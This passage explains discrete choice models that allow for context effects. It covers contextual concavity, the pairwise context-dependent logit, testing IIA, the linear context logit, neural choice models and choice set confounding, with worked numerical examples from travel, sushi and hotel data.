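Kivetz and colleagues kept the attributes and tested specific formulas. Their method starts with individual tastes, which researchers can measure with conjoint analysis, a survey technique that estimates how much a person values each level of each attribute. A formula then adjusts these values to the choice set. In their contextual concavity model, people judge each attribute from the lowest score in the set, and each further gain counts for less:

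V(x) = (t₁(x) − lowest t₁)^c₁ + (t₂(x) − lowest t₂)^c₂

The exponents c₁ and c₂ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose both are 0.5. In a choice between (4, 2) and (3, 3), each option is 1 point above the lowest score on one attribute, so both are worth 1. Adding (2, 4) makes (3, 3) the middle option. It is now 1 point above the lowest score on both attributes and is worth 2, while each end option is 2 points above on one attribute and is worth √2, or about 1.41. The formula also produces an attraction effect. Adding the decoy (4, 1) to a choice between (4, 2) and (2, 4) raises the value of the target, (4, 2), from 1.41 to 2.41 and the value of the competitor, (2, 4), from 1.41 to 1.73.

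The other three models were a normalized version of this one, a loss-aversion model and a model based on the 1993 comparison term. Kivetz and colleagues compared them with value maximization, and with a stronger alternative that corrected for possible biases in measuring people's values. Including context improved the fit and the predictions. Models with a single reference point did better than those that compare every option with every other, as the 1993 model does. Contextual concavity and loss aversion were equivalent in practice, so the researchers couldn't tell from these choices which was the psychological cause.

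Measuring each person's tastes separately makes it less likely that differences in taste will be mistaken for context effects. However, Kivetz and colleagues did not estimate the strength of context effects separately for each person.

### Keeping only the pairwise effects

A researcher who uses such formulas still has to decide which context effects to look for. Universal logit avoids this, but it has 4,097 parameters for ten options. Seshadri and colleagues developed a model between universal and ordinary logit. They began by splitting universal logit's utility into the effects of ever larger groups of rivals:

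u(x|C) = v(x) + (sum of v(x|y) over rivals y) + (sum of v(x|y, z) over pairs of rivals) + …

A model that keeps only v(x), the option's basic value, is ordinary logit. Adding the separate effect of each rival gives the context-dependent random utility model. Its utilities depend on the choice set, so despite its name it isn't a random utility model in the usual sense.

The two kinds of term can be merged into one. Define u_xz = v(x|z) − v(z), and add it up over all rivals z of x:

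sum of u_xz = v(x) + (sum of v(x|z) over rivals z) − (sum of v over the whole set)

The last sum is the same for every option in the set, so it cancels in the logit formula:

P_C(x) = exp(sum of u_xz over rivals z of x) / (sum of exp(sum of u_yz over rivals z of y) over all y in C)

Each u_xz measures how much the presence of z raises or lowers the utility of x. With n options there are n(n − 1) such numbers, but one is redundant because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the choice probabilities. This leaves n(n − 1) − 1 parameters, or 89 for ten options.

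The model gives the common-sense shares for the red and blue buses if each bus lowers the other's utility by ln 2, about 0.69, and all other effects are zero. When only the car and one bus are on offer, each gets 50% of the choices. When all three are on offer, the car's utility is 0 and each bus's is −0.69, so the car gets 50% and each bus gets 25%.

With three options, the model has five parameters, the same number as universal logit, and can fit any choice shares above zero. It can be tested only with four or more options, because it assumes that adding z changes the log-odds between x and y by the same amount whatever else is in the set.

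For 100 options, the model has 9,899 parameters. To reduce the number, Seshadri and colleagues gave each option two short lists of numbers, a target vector t_x and a context vector c_x, and set u_xz = c_z·t_x. The utility of x is then

u(x|C) = (sum of c_z over rivals z)·t_x

With two numbers per vector, 100 options require only 400. The formula closely resembles w(C)·t(x), the simplified version of the 1993 model. The sum of the rivals' context vectors serves as the weights, and the target vector serves as the attribute scores. Seshadri and colleagues therefore present their model as a way to learn the Tversky–Simonson model from data.

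There are two differences, however. The target vectors are estimated from people's choices, so their entries need not correspond to attributes such as price or speed. Also, because the sum leaves out an option's own context vector, the weights differ slightly from one option to another within a set. The model can therefore rank a middle option first, which a single set of weights can't do when the options lie on a straight line.

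### Why one set size is not enough

No amount of data from sets of a single size can determine the parameters. Suppose all the data come from sets of three and each rival raises the utility of x by 1, so x gains 2 in every set. The choice shares would be the same if rivals had no effect on x but x lowered the utility of each of them by 2. Choices from pairs could distinguish the two explanations, since x would gain 1 relative to its rival under the first and 2 under the second. Seshadri and colleagues proved that choices from all sets of two different sizes are enough, provided that at least one size is neither two nor the total number of options.

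A model can still predict well when its parameters are not unique. In one dataset, people saw three nature photographs at a time and picked the one least like the other two. Context matters by design, because a beach stands out between two mountains but not between a mountain and another beach. The data covered 120 photographs and 3,355 sets of three. Seshadri and colleagues added a penalty for large parameters, which selects one solution from the many that fit equally well. The model then predicted new choices much better than ordinary logit or mixed logit, in which several groups of people each have fixed tastes.

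### Testing IIA

Ordinary logit is a special case of the pairwise model, which gives a test of IIA. The researcher fits both models to the same data and calculates

D = 2 × (log-likelihood of the pairwise model − log-likelihood of logit)

The pairwise model always fits at least as well, so the test is whether its fit improves by more than chance would explain. If IIA holds and the sample is large, D follows a chi-squared distribution with n(n − 2) degrees of freedom. With six options, D would then exceed 36.4 only 5% of the time.

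Seshadri and colleagues checked the test on simulated choices among six options. When IIA was true, the test wrongly rejected it slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should. A similar test based on universal logit rejected IIA far too often unless the sample was very large. When IIA was false, both tests nearly always rejected it.

They then used two surveys of travel in the San Francisco area, with 5,029 choices of how to get to work and 3,157 of how to get to a shopping center. The available options differed from person to person. The test rejected IIA with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. The pairwise model also predicted the held-out fifth of the data better than logit and mixed logit did.

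IIA may be false even when a test like this doesn't reject it. Ten options form 1,013 sets of two or more, and violations could occur in only a few of them. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, proved that the number of choices any general test needs for a low worst-case error rate grows exponentially with the number of options. The pairwise test needs fewer choices because it checks for only one kind of violation, so it can miss others.

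### Weights that follow the average option

The pairwise model treats products as labels, so it can't say anything about a new one. In *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, Kiran Tomlinson and Austin Benson returned to measured attributes. Their linear context logit is an ordinary logit model within each set, with the weights

w(C) = θ + A·t̄(C)

where θ is a list of basic weights and t̄(C) is the list of average attribute scores in the set. A is a table with a row and a column for each attribute. The entry in row p and column q is the change in the weight on attribute p when the average of attribute q rises by one. In the restaurant example, the entry for the effect of price on speed is −1. When the average price is one unit below normal, the weight on speed therefore rises from 1 to 2.

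With d attributes, the model has d² + d parameters. Every local maximum of its likelihood is a global maximum, so a computer can reliably find the best fit. But the model applies the same weights to every option in a set, so it handles middle options poorly. Tomlinson and Benson note that effects like compromise depend on how several options relate to one another, and leave a general method for learning such effects to future work.

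Tomlinson and Benson's clearest result comes from a Japanese food survey. Each of 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, drawn at random from 100, and Tomlinson and Benson treated the top-ranked one as the person's choice. People who saw oilier sushi were more averse to oiliness (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶). The weight on oiliness fell by 0.26 for each standard deviation increase in the average oiliness of the ten. This effect is small in practice because the average of ten random items varies only about a third as much as a single item.

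The menus were random, so a taste for oily sushi can't have determined what people saw, but differences in taste could still explain the result. When a menu has more oily options, people who love oily sushi divide their choices among more of them, so each gets a smaller share. Fitting a single logit model to everyone would then produce a lower weight on oiliness, even if nobody's weights had changed. Tomlinson and Benson suggest that the result could be an example of the similarity effect.

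A comparison with mixed logit helps separate the two explanations. Tomlinson and Benson used as many groups as there were attributes, which gives mixed logit almost the same number of parameters as the linear context logit. The linear context logit fitted better in all seven of their datasets on sushi, hotels, cars and the shapes of voting districts. Its advantage was less consistent in predicting choices that were not used to fit the models. The table shows how each model ranked the chosen option, from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so lower numbers are better.

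| Dataset | Logit | Linear context logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.273 | 0.274 | 0.272 |
| Hotel bookings on Expedia | 0.386 | 0.380 | 0.320 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 0.294 | 0.266 | 0.293 |

Mixed logit predicted better in four of the seven datasets, the linear context logit did so in two, and they tied in one. The linear context logit predicted better in ten of 13 datasets on how people form connections in social networks. A model can fit better but rank the options less accurately, because fit depends on the exact probabilities and ranking only on their order. Tomlinson and Benson also combined the two ideas in a mixture of models with context-dependent weights, which fitted significantly better than mixed logit in all 13 network datasets.

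### Neural choice models

The average is only one possible summary of a choice set, and a neural network can learn others. Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, give each option the value

V(x) = w(C)·μ(F(x) − r(C))

Here F turns an option's attributes into several scores, r(C) is a reference point that depends on the set, and μ is an S-shaped curve that gives losses more weight than gains. Neural networks learn the reference point and the weights w(C) from data. If the scores are numerous and complex enough, the model can reproduce any rule that picks one option from each set. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained it to predict clicks on flights, hotels and news articles, and reported that allowing for context improved the predictions.

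It is hard to tell which context effects such a network has learned. DeepHalo, the 2026 model by Zhang and colleagues, makes this easier by letting the researcher limit how many options can act together. With a limit of one rival at a time, DeepHalo produces the same kind of effects as the pairwise model, but uses attributes as inputs.

### When tastes determine the options

In the survey about alternative-fuel cars, each person chose among six hypothetical vehicles. A linear context logit fitted to the responses showed a stronger preference for trucks when the set contained more trucks, and the same was true of vans and station wagons. Tomlinson and Benson found that the survey's designers had shown people vehicles similar to the one their household planned to buy next. The pattern arose because people who already wanted trucks were shown more of them, not because seeing more trucks made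 people want one.

Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, call this problem choice set confounding and illustrate it with pets. Suppose that 40 people are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat a quarter of the time, and 120 are dog people, who choose a dog three quarters of the time. Nobody ever chooses a fish. Most cat people see only a cat and a dog, while most dog people also see a fish:

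| Options on offer | Cat people | Dog people | Share choosing a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Cat, dog and fish | 10 | 90 | 70% |

Adding the fish seems to make dogs more popular, which violates regularity, although the fish affects no one's choice. Pooling people with fixed tastes can't produce this violation if everyone is equally likely to see each set of options, but it can if people's tastes affect which set they see. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that, with such confounding, a population in which everyone obeys IIA can produce any choice shares.

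Tomlinson and colleagues then returned to the San Francisco surveys, which also contain violations of regularity. Adding pairwise context effects to ordinary logit improved the fit significantly, as Seshadri and colleagues had found. But once the model included information about the travelers, context effects no longer improved the fit significantly in either survey. They concluded that confounding was a more likely explanation than context. In the Expedia data, context effects remained significant after similar adjustments. That evidence is stronger, but the website had recorded only details of the search, such as the length of stay and the number of guests, so differences in taste could still explain some of the effect.

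One remedy is to weight each choice by one divided by the probability that this kind of person would see that set. In the pet example, a cat person has a 1 in 4 chance of seeing the fish and counts as 4 people in the second row, while a dog person has a 3 in 4 chance and counts as 4/3. After weighting, both rows represent 40 cat people and 120 dog people, as in the whole population, and the share choosing a dog is 62.5% in each. When Tomlinson and colleagues applied this method to the hotel bookings, the choices became more consistent with value maximization, and the estimated importance of price fell. They suggest that many users had seen hotels that already suited them and then picked the cheapest.

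This remedy works only if the data include the characteristics that determined the sets, and if every kind of person had some chance of seeing each set. When those characteristics are missing, the options a person saw can be a clue to their tastes. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped online shoppers by the products they had seen and fitted a separate model to each group. These models predicted choices better than a mixture model that inferred the groups from choices alone.

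By the same reasoning, u_xz in the pairwise model may measure either how much the presence of z changes the value of x or how much people who are offered z tend to like x. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, so researchers can't use the model's fit to tell which is correct. Assigning the options at random rules out the second interpretation, but people's tastes still differ, so researchers also need either repeated choices by the same people or a violation of regularity to show that context changes individual preferences.
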